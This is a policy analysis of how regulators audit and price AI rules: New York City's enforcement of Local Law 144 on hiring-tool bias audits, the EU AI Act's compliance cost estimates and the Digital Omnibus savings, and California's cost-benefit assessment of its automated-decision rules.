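Governments can save most of their own auditing costs by making companies pay for audits and investigating only when somebody complains. New York City does this under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes the law as the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion has to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. A group's *impact ratio* is its rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

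US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet that threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a lawsuit under other laws.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and a job applicant can't tell from outside whether it does. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a software score half the weight and divides the rest equally between an interview and a test, but not if it gives the score and the interview equal weight.

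About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers, and some may have emailed their notices or posted the report where the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that should and don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

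*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search, which collected 44 reports covering 116 audits between July 2023 and early November 2024. It still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applications. That software often includes automated screening, but not always in a form that the law covers, so the gap raises suspicion of noncompliance without proving it.

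The city saves money by not keeping a public collection of the audits, but this leaves researchers and job seekers to find them on their own. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could follow a tool's results over time unless someone had saved a copy. A compulsory public register would have taken the city some work, but far less than having every researcher and job seeker repeat the search.

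Published audits are a poor guide to all hiring tools, just as appeals are a poor guide to all decisions. An employer with a bad result has an obvious reason not to publish it, or to decide that the law doesn't apply. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's study were above 0.8, which is reassuring only about the tools whose audits were published.

Missing data can also hide a disparity. In an invented audit, a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.83. It also selects 40 of 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 400 were women, the true rate for women would be 20.7% and the ratio 0.69. That is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be enough to push real tools below 0.8. They also criticise audits that used test data or combined data in ways readers couldn't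 follow. Pooling data from several employers could hide skewed hiring at one of them.

### What happened when the state checked the city

Complaints were supposed to alert New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to violations. In an audit dated 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

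Some complaints about hiring tools probably never reached the department. The state's auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, to see what happened to people with such a complaint. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls were misrouted and didn't get to the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. But better routing would help only people who already suspect a violation, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to call.

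The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies published the results. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It therefore saved work both by reviewing few companies and by reviewing them superficially.

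Even the state's count provides little information about most employers, because the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. These employers had at least tried to comply. Neither review covered employers that should have commissioned an audit but never did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it mostly waited for complaints and received only two, so it would have seen little evidence either way. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more help from technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without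 them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

Penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, could make up for rare checks. If complying cost an employer $20,000 a year (an invented figure), the maximum fine would make compliance cheaper once the chance of being fined was above 3.7%. At the minimum rate, the chance would have to be above 11%. There were only two complaints in two years, so most employers can reasonably expect a much lower chance. Publishing a bad audit can also invite a discrimination lawsuit, which, as Wright and colleagues point out, may cost far more than the fine.

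### Changes in 2026

The city has since given the department more resources. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450 in the 2027 fiscal year, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division could provide the technical knowledge that earlier reviews lacked. But it serves the whole department, whose biggest success this year was a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

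Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that an organisation can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. The declaration may discourage excuses, but it gives the department no information about which employers use a tool that needs an audit.

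A City Council bill, still in committee in June, would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists the office's main tasks as receiving and answering complaints, running an online portal for them and recommending enforcement. A portal would avoid the misdirected phone calls, but most of the office's information would still come from people who complain. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

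The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A state audit criticized this in September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. A longer list is better, but it can't show how many tools the agencies left out.

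Random inspections would address this gap in both cases. If the department picked 200 employers at random and spent ten hours on each, asking what software they use and how much weight they give it, the work would cost about $120,000 at the invented agency's rates, or 3% of the new research division's budget. The department could then estimate the share of employers breaking the law to within seven percentage points. It is less clear what it could do if an employer refused to answer. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely uses it.

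## How the EU estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act

Employers pay for the audits that New York's hiring law requires, so the city's budget shows little of what the law costs. A government that regulates this way has to estimate companies' costs separately, as the European Commission did in 2021 for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's most expensive duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who gets benefits, and AI that controls the safety of products such as lifts. Companies that provide these systems must, among other things, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling a system.

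The Commission relied on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study's figures imply that the Act would cost the European economy from about €1 billion to more than €30 billion over five years, depending on the assumptions.

### Hours, wages and what firms already do

The study uses the *standard cost model*, a method for pricing paperwork and other legal duties that originated in the Netherlands. In its simplest form, the formula is:

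cost = hours per task × hourly wage × times per year × number of firms

Suppose a law requires 1,000 firms to write a report twice a year, and each report takes ten hours at €32 an hour. The reports cost €640,000 a year. If 600 of the firms would write them anyway, the law causes only €256,000 of that. The estimate includes only this incremental cost, so it depends on the *baseline*, which is what firms would do without the law. EU officials call this "business as usual".

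The incremental cost of a law can depend entirely on the baseline, which is what an organization already does without the law. A new law requiring the invented benefits agency to read a yearly sample of 1,825 decisions would add $54,750 in costs if the agency had never done this, and nothing if it already did.

### The cost of one AI system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks behind five requirements and took the time for each from German government tables of standard times for tasks of different difficulty. It valued each hour at €32, the EU average for the information and communication industry, then added the cost of extra staff, security tests and data.

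| Requirement | Hours | Labour at €32 an hour | Extra staff, services and data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

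The total is less precise than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of it doesn't come from timed tasks. The largest item, €12,800, covers a fifth of a full-time post. Industry representatives told the researchers that an hourly wage of €32 was too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it as an average for the whole EU. Doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000.

The €7,764 for human oversight can hardly include checking individual decisions. It would pay for about 485 half-hour reviews, while the invented agency needs 10,000 a year just for its riskiest cases. The organisations that use these systems will pay most of the cost of case reviews.

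The study's most quoted figure, 17%, is the €29,277 compliance cost as a share of the €170,000 cost of developing a high-risk system. It applies only to a company that would otherwise do none of the required work. Renda and colleagues expected companies' existing practices to reduce the compliance cost by 36% in 2025, to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost.

The 36% is a reasonable guess, not the result of asking companies what they already did. The researchers assumed that IT companies, which use data most intensively, would do half of the work anyway, and that other industries would do less, in proportion to their use of data. This put transport companies at about 6% to start with. The researchers then assumed that the other industries would catch up, with transport reaching 34% by 2025.

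The Commission's own impact assessment gave an even lower estimate. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) restates its main figure as a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures. Much of the difference is presumably due to the Commission assuming that these companies already do more of the required work.

### Certificates and quality systems

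The company has to pay both to meet the requirements and to show that it meets them. Renda and colleagues expected an independent certifier to check compliance, and estimated the cost of two procedures.

In the first, the certifier examines a single product, at an estimated cost of €16,800 to €23,000. At the upper figure, the company spends 150 hours on documents and pays for about 49 hours of the certifier's time, at €300 to €400 an hour. The lower figure applies when the product already needs a certificate under another law, so the certifier can use some of the same tests for both.

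However, experts from the medical-device industry told the researchers that certifiers rarely examine software this way. Testing it exhaustively is practically impossible, and a certifier that misses a defect could face legal consequences. Many companies might therefore be unable to use the cheaper procedure.

In the second procedure, as with medical devices, the certifier audits the company's quality management system and reviews each product's documents. For a company with 100 employees and no such system, Renda and colleagues put the initial cost at €193,000 to €330,000, including certification of the first product. Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 pays for a full-time employee and €9,000 for an audit. A second product would add €13,000 to €37,500, since the company would already have its procedures in place.

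A company that only has to upgrade an existing quality system would initially spend €117,750 to €174,800. The study lists the same €71,400 a year for this company, but also notes that the employee's salary is indistinguishable from business as usual. Incremental costs normally exclude spending a company would make anyway, so removing the salary leaves at most €9,000 a year.

The evidence for these figures is thin. They come mainly from interviews with one expert at Philips, Koen Cobbaert, although six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought them the most realistic. They also leave out outside legal advice and the cost of waiting for a certificate, which typically takes more than a year for medical devices.

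### How the total reached €30 billion

To estimate the cost for the whole economy, Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of European spending on AI by €170,000, the size of their reference system. The higher forecast for 2025, €66.3 billion, gives about 390,000 such systems. At €29,277 per system, compliance would cost €11.4 billion, or €7.3 billion after allowing for existing practice. The researchers then assumed that 10% of AI is high-risk, which reduces the cost to €726 million. The lower forecast gives €347 million.

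The table adds up the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 under the higher forecast, without certification, and shows how the total changes with the high-risk share.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | No required work done already | With existing practice subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
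| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. That is roughly the figure at the bottom of the middle column. CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that most AI is not high-risk and that companies already do some of the required work. Both objections are correct, but the first has a much larger effect. Reducing the high-risk share from 100% to 10% lowers the total by 90%, while subtracting the work companies already do lowers it by only 23%.

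The Commission's estimate of the high-risk share, 5% to 15%, is also poorly supported. Renda and colleagues admitted that nobody knew the true figure, which would depend on how lawmakers defined "high-risk". Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a new assessment in his *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He pointed out that the industries in which the Act identifies high-risk uses account for up to 35% of the European economy.

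CEPS had already answered a similar claim by the Center for Data Innovation by pointing out that the Act covers particular uses rather than whole industries. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides whom to admit, but universities also use plenty of other software. This is a good reason to think 35% is too high, but it doesn't show that 10% is right. If experts agreed on what the draft law meant, they could have classified a random sample of 400 AI products under it and measured a share of about 10% to within three percentage points.

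The totals also seem to include only one year of costs for each system, although the study describes the €29,277 as an annual cost. If a system needs a fifth of an employee's time for five years, the four uncounted years would cost €51,200, more than the original estimate.

The estimates also don't account for how companies might react. Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk products altogether. If a quarter of these products never reached the market, the estimate for 2025 would fall from €726 million to about €545 million. The lower figure would not include the loss to customers who had to go without those products.

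### What a small company would pay

The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that requires a quality management system. CEPS replied that its own figures were different and that the Center had probably added the €330,000 cost of setting up the system to the €71,400 cost of maintaining it. CEPS also said that only a company without a quality system would pay the full amount.

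The last point is fair, but the Center's figure isn't a mistake. It is close to the top of the study's range for a company with 100 employees and no quality system, which would spend €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year. For a company with 50 employees, the range is €216,000 to €319,000. The Center's figure is therefore a reasonable upper limit on what one kind of company would spend in its first year, but it is a poor estimate for small businesses in general.

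The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality system out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had quality systems and that including the cost would be "misleading". That may be true of established companies, but Renda and colleagues thought that small firms were less likely to have a quality system. An average can also understate the cost to companies without one. If 90 of 100 companies already have one and the other ten must each spend €400,000, the average is €40,000, but a start-up without a quality system must consider the full €400,000 when deciding whether to enter the market.

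Voss calculated that a quality system costing €400,000 would reduce the average small or medium-sized company's profit of €1 million by 40%. He described that cost as a minimum, although it is the top of the study's range. Most of it is a one-off cost, so the reduction would be about 7% in later years. His stronger criticisms concerned the €32 wage, which he questioned, and the study's omission of lawyers' and consultants' fees, which a small firm without its own legal department can hardly avoid.

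In late 2022 the consultancy Intellera tried to estimate small firms' costs more directly. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and €23.2 million in revenue.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS method, based on the value of the AI the firm sells | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
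| CEPS method, based on research and development spending | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Cost of the required tasks and software | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| Same, with help from EU-supported innovation centres | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

The first result is implausible because nearly half of the employees would have to work on compliance. Pellegrino and colleagues explain that sales figures for AI include hardware and customer service, which have little to do with the Act's requirements. Mistaking the 17% for a share of a company's revenue gives far too high a cost.

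The third method is more convincing because it starts from the work a company has to do. However, it describes an invented company, and Pellegrino and colleagues wanted further research to test the model against real data. They also left out the cost of a risk management system, as the CEPS study had. The CEPS team had finished most of its work before the Commission published its draft law, which made such a system compulsory.

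### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The final Act, adopted in 2024, also contained duties that the 2021 estimates did not cover. For example, lawmakers added a requirement that companies that provide or use AI give their staff *AI literacy*, an adequate understanding of the systems they work with. This duty has applied since February 2025, even to companies whose AI poses little risk.

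The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk duties, and many member states were late in naming authorities to enforce the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package that amends several digital laws.

The changes to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postpone the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

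The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole digital package could save up to €5 billion by 2029. The staff document attributes savings of €297 million to €433 million a year to the changes to the AI Act.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Replace companies' AI literacy duty with encouragement by governments | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
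| Delay high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision from member states to the EU's AI Office | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop requiring registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

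These figures are for the proposal, which lawmakers changed before adopting it. For example, they added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

More than half of the total depends on the assumption that the literacy duty costs each company €1,000 a year. The European Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. About 36% of those who answered the question put their extra cost at up to €10,000, and another 17% at €10,000 to €50,000. Because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their staff anyway, the Commission chose an average of "up to" €1,000, without showing how it arrived at that figure. If the cost were €300 per company, the saving would be €67 million.

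The estimated saving from the delay depends on the same survey. The Commission asked how much the cost of compliance would rise without standards. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% an increase of 50% to 80%, and 27% an increase of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

The Commission doesn't explain how it got an average of 34% from these answers. The midpoints of the ranges, with 80% for the highest group, produce exactly that result if companies that gave no figure count as zero. Leaving them out raises the average to 57% and the saving to €113–340 million. The percentages imply that at most 30 companies answered the question, which is very few for an estimate covering the whole EU.

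The table also lists this saving as annual, although it would end once the standards were ready. But it leaves out the ordinary costs that companies can put off during the delay.

The estimate for simpler documents seems to contain a small mistake. The Commission starts with 38,000 companies and says that 41% of them use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission's figure is 1,250, apparently because it left out the 41%.

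eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* attributes savings of €225 million a year to simplified documentation, but in the Commission's table, nearly all of that comes from the literacy duty.

The estimate also leaves out the savings from the Commission's proposal to let about 7,000 more small companies use simpler quality management systems, which may be the most valuable change for small companies. If each saved €20,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would rise by €140 million a year.

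### The protection lost through the delay

Companies save money if the high-risk duties start later, but job applicants and benefit claimants go without the protection for longer. I-Com (2026), an Italian research institute, reports that many groups feared the simplification would affect fundamental rights too much, while others found it too modest. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and objects that the Commission proposed the changes without a comprehensive impact assessment.

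The Commission acknowledged in its staff document that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It called this proportionate because applying the duties on time might be practically impossible or extremely costly. But it didn't estimate the lost benefits in money, so the table contains only savings. In the terms of Posner's rule, the table counts the fall in procedure costs but leaves out any rise in error costs.

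Over the 16-month delay for listed uses, the Commission's estimated saving from waiting for standards comes to roughly €90 million to €270 million. Compensation in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could reach €900 million. If the delay created a 10% chance of an equally expensive failure that the Act would have prevented, the expected loss would cancel the lower saving, and a 30% chance would cancel the higher one.

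Nobody knows the chance of harm, but it may be small because the duties protect people only if companies know how to follow them. Without standards, some companies would also have spent heavily on the wrong checks. These are good reasons for some delay, but the Commission could still have published a rough range for the harm, as it did for the savings.

### Costs measured after the fact

Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost in practice, because the first of them start in December 2027. The survey gives some indication of what companies have spent on preparing, but its respondents were estimating their own costs. In November 2025 the Commission wrote that there were no reliable calculations of what the Act cost businesses. It plans to evaluate the Act in 2029.

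Asking companies afterwards what they spent may not settle how much compliance costs. Renda and colleagues cite surveys about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with very different results. In one from 2019, 51% of small businesses had spent €1,000 to €50,000 on compliance and 18% had spent more. In another, by DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000.

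The Commission could get better figures by asking a random sample of AI providers to record what they spend on testing, documentation and quality systems before December 2027. By 2029, few companies will remember which of this work they would have done without the law.

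## How California set costs against benefits in its rules on automated decisions

The European Commission estimated how much companies would save if the AI Act's high-risk duties started later, but not how the delay would harm the people those duties protect. California's privacy regulator estimated both the costs and the benefits of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity. It expects the rules to cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years and to bring $282 billion in benefits. That benefit estimate covers only reductions in cybercrime and includes nothing for preventing wrong decisions by software.

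Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 to enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act. California requires an economic assessment of any rule with an expected impact of more than $50 million in a year. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, August 2024), written for the agency, estimated the effects of its draft rules on automated decisions. The agency opened the draft for comment that November, narrowed it in May 2025 and adopted the final rules in July 2025.

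### What the rules require

Most of the cost comes from cybersecurity audits, which have little to do with automated decisions. A business needs one every year if it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its revenue exceeds about $28 million and it handles personal information about at least 250,000 people or households, or sensitive information about at least 50,000 people. An independent auditor, who may be an employee, examines protections such as encryption, access controls and staff training, but doesn't check whether the business's software makes correct decisions.

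A business prepares its own *risk assessment* before activities such as selling personal information, handling sensitive information or letting software make an important decision about someone. It writes down why it wants to use the information, who would benefit, how people's privacy could suffer and what safeguards it plans. It has to review the assessment at least every three years. The assessment resembles an internal governance audit because it records the company's reasoning but doesn't measure an error rate.

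The *duties for automated decisions* apply when software alone makes a "significant decision" about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The business must tell people in advance, explain how the software works and let them opt out. If someone asks, it must also explain how the software reached the decision. A business can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision. It can also refuse them for hiring, admissions, and the allocation of work and pay, if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

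### How the researchers estimated the costs

No database lists the businesses that the privacy law covers, so Behnke and colleagues estimated their number from payroll and industry statistics. They calculated that 24,667 California businesses have more than $28 million in revenue, and added 27,659 smaller ones. Nearly all of the smaller businesses are in industries where a firm could plausibly trade in the information of 100,000 people, and the researchers assumed that every firm in those industries does. They concede that the total of 52,326 is probably too high. If firms with fewer than five employees never handle that much information, the total drops to about 31,000.

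For risk assessments, the researchers assumed 120 hours of work. They valued each hour at $56.40, the average wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers:

120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

For the automated-decision duties, they assumed that a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours:

240 to 360 hours × $91.14 = $21,874 to $32,810 per business

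The estimated hours for risk assessments came from conversations with people in the industry, while those for automated decisions came from the researchers' own understanding of the rules and how they compared with the other duties.

Behnke and colleagues had no data on how many of the 52,326 businesses would have to do either kind of work, so they averaged the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of them. The table uses 300 hours, the midpoint, for automated decisions.

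| Share of businesses | Number | Risk assessments, first year | Automated-decision duties, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million | $1,431 million |
| Average | – | $207 million | $835 million |

Taking this average assumes that 58% of businesses have to comply, but nobody had any evidence for that share. The share also affects the total cost more than the other assumptions do. Raising it from 25% to 100% quadruples the total. If lawyers did all the work on risk assessments, the cost per business would rise to about $12,000, which is less than double.

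The privacy agency could have narrowed this range by asking a random sample of 400 businesses whether they let software make such decisions. If they answered honestly, it could have estimated the share to within five percentage points. For another question, the researchers did check a small sample of 100 businesses' websites for advertisements. They found none and assumed that 2% of businesses use personal information only for their own advertising. That assumption is at least consistent with the sample, since finding none in 100 rules out only shares above about 3%.

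Cybersecurity audits cost much more than either of the other duties.

| Annual revenue | Businesses | Hours per audit | Hourly rate | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 18,409 | 750 | $75 | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 6,195 | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| Over $1 billion | 563 | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

Behnke and colleagues reduced the estimated audit cost by 30% for businesses that already used a recognised security framework. They estimated that 10% of the smallest group, 20% of the middle group and half of the largest did so. With this reduction, the audits came to $2.05 billion in the first year. Changes to older privacy rules, such as requiring businesses to tell people where wrong information about them came from, added $369 million. The first-year total was $3.5 billion, and the automated-decision duties made up less than a quarter of it.

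### Which decisions lost coverage

The draft rules applied to software that made a decision or "substantially facilitated" a person's decision, but the final rules apply only to software that replaces the person. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This part of the rules therefore places no duties on an employer whose recruiter reads each CV as well as the software's score, but it does apply if the recruiter just clicks "approve".

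The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services such as groceries and fuel from the list of significant decisions. Assigning work to independent contractors no longer counts, although assigning it to employees does. This part of the rules also no longer covers businesses for profiling people for targeted advertising, analysing them in public places or using their information to train decision-making software. Some monitoring of job applicants, employees and students still requires a risk assessment, but people no longer have a right to opt out of the monitoring.

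The final rules also weakened risk assessments. The draft would have barred businesses from using personal information if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final version instead states that preventing such use is the goal of a risk assessment. It also drops the requirement that businesses record whether they evaluated their decision-making software for accuracy and discrimination, which was the part of the assessment closest to a system audit.

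The agency said it changed the rules in this way mainly to make them simpler for businesses to follow "at this time" and to bring them closer to privacy laws elsewhere, as some public comments had recommended. It may widen the definitions again later.

### Why the cost fell by half

The agency reduced its ten-year cost estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. It published a breakdown only for the final rules, but one for the draft can be worked out from Behnke and colleagues' figures. They assumed that the audits, risk assessments and automated-decision duties would each cost 15% to 30% of their first-year amount in every later year. Adding nine years at the midpoint, 22.5%, to the first-year costs gives almost exactly the agency's old total.

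| | Draft (recalculated) | Final rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6,206 million | $3,438 million | $2,768 million |
| Automated-decision duties | $2,525 million | $448 million | $2,077 million |
| Risk assessments | $625 million | $621 million | $4 million |
| Changes to older privacy rules | $369 million | $328 million | $41 million |
| Total | $9,725 million | $4,835 million | $4,890 million |

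Simpler reports should cut the hours needed for cybersecurity audits by about 25%, which explains part of the reduction in their estimated cost. The rest comes from a change in the baseline. The agency decided that existing law already required every business to follow a security framework, so it applied the 30% discount to all of them. This lowered the estimate by between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion, depending on which change one counts first, but didn't reduce the work for any business.

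For automated decisions, the agency replaced the three shares with a single share of 10%, or 5,233 businesses. It based this on its "knowledge and expertise" and cited no survey. The savings from narrowing the rules depend on how many businesses the draft would have covered. They come to about $0.6 billion over ten years if the draft would have covered 25% of businesses, and about $3.9 billion if it would have covered 100%.

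The agency estimated that each risk assessment would take 10% less time and that 2% fewer businesses would need one. Those reductions should have lowered the estimated cost to about $550 million, but it hardly changed, and the agency doesn't explain why. Newer wage figures might account for some of the difference.

### How less cybercrime became worth $282 billion

Behnke and colleagues priced only one benefit, a reduction in seven kinds of cybercrime, including identity theft, ransomware and fraud through hacked business email accounts. They credited it to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments together, because they couldn't separate the two. For each year, the calculation was:

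benefit = reported losses × 5 × 12.6%

The researchers expected reported losses of $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036, which gives benefits of $1.5 billion and $66.3 billion.

The multiplier of five comes from an FBI finding that only about 20% of the victims of the ransomware group Hive had reported the crime. Behnke and colleagues found no reporting rates for other crimes, so they applied this one to all seven. But victims may be more likely to report large losses than small ones. If so, unreported crimes cost less on average than reported ones, and multiplying by five overstates the total loss.

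The 12.6% comes from a 2023 IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at organisations that largely failed to comply with security rules. Behnke and colleagues call this a conservative estimate of what their rules would achieve. However, a company that ignores security rules probably has other weaknesses, so making it commission an audit might not reduce its losses by that much. The company would still have to repair any weaknesses the audit found. The survey also measured the cost of a breach, not the number of breaches.

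The forecast of rising losses has by far the largest effect. For each crime, the researchers divided the total percentage growth from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, then apparently compounded the result. This method exaggerates fast growth. If losses from one crime rose from $100 million to $800 million in seven years, they grew by 700%, which the method turns into 100% a year. The correct annual rate is about 35%. Losses that doubled every year would have reached $12.8 billion, 16 times the actual figure.

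The results are hard to believe. With unreported crimes included, losses in 2036 would be $526 billion, or about $13,400 for every resident of California. In 2023, Californians reported nearly $2.2 billion in losses from all internet crimes, according to the FBI data that Behnke and colleagues cite.

If losses instead stayed at the 2027 level, the benefits would be about $15 billion over ten years, still three times the cost of the final rules. If the estimate also counted only reported losses, the benefits would be about $3 billion, less than the cost. The cybersecurity audits may therefore be worthwhile, but the claim that benefits are 58 times as large as costs depends almost entirely on the forecast.

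The agency's job figures also depend on the savings from prevented crime. Its economic model projects that the final rules will eliminate 92,000 jobs in 2028 but create 358,000 by 2037, because people and businesses will spend the money that criminals would otherwise have taken. The early losses also look too large, because for the draft rules the model projected a $31 billion drop in investment from $3.5 billion in compliance costs.

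### Why the stricter option looks worse

California asks agencies to compare a proposed rule with a stricter alternative and a less strict one. The less strict alternative would have required fewer cybersecurity audits and left out profiling for advertising. The stricter one would have required audits of all 52,326 businesses and more work on risk assessments and automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025, gives ten-year totals for both alternatives. The table also includes the draft rule's totals.

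| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules | $186 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less strict option | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Stricter option | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the final rules cost less than the less strict option and have greater benefits than the stricter one. This is probably because the agency updated only the figures for its own rules. The benefits of the other two options match the estimates that Behnke and colleagues made in August 2024.

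The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion because the estimate covers different years, so the rise doesn't show that the rules improved. The old estimate covered 2027 to 2036, and the new one covers 2028 to 2037, replacing a year with $1.5 billion in benefits with one with $111 billion. That change alone would raise the total to about $295 billion. The agency attributes the growth in benefits to the cumulative effect of less cybercrime once the rules are fully in force. But it phased in the cybersecurity audits, which delays some of the benefits and probably explains why the total is lower than $295 billion.

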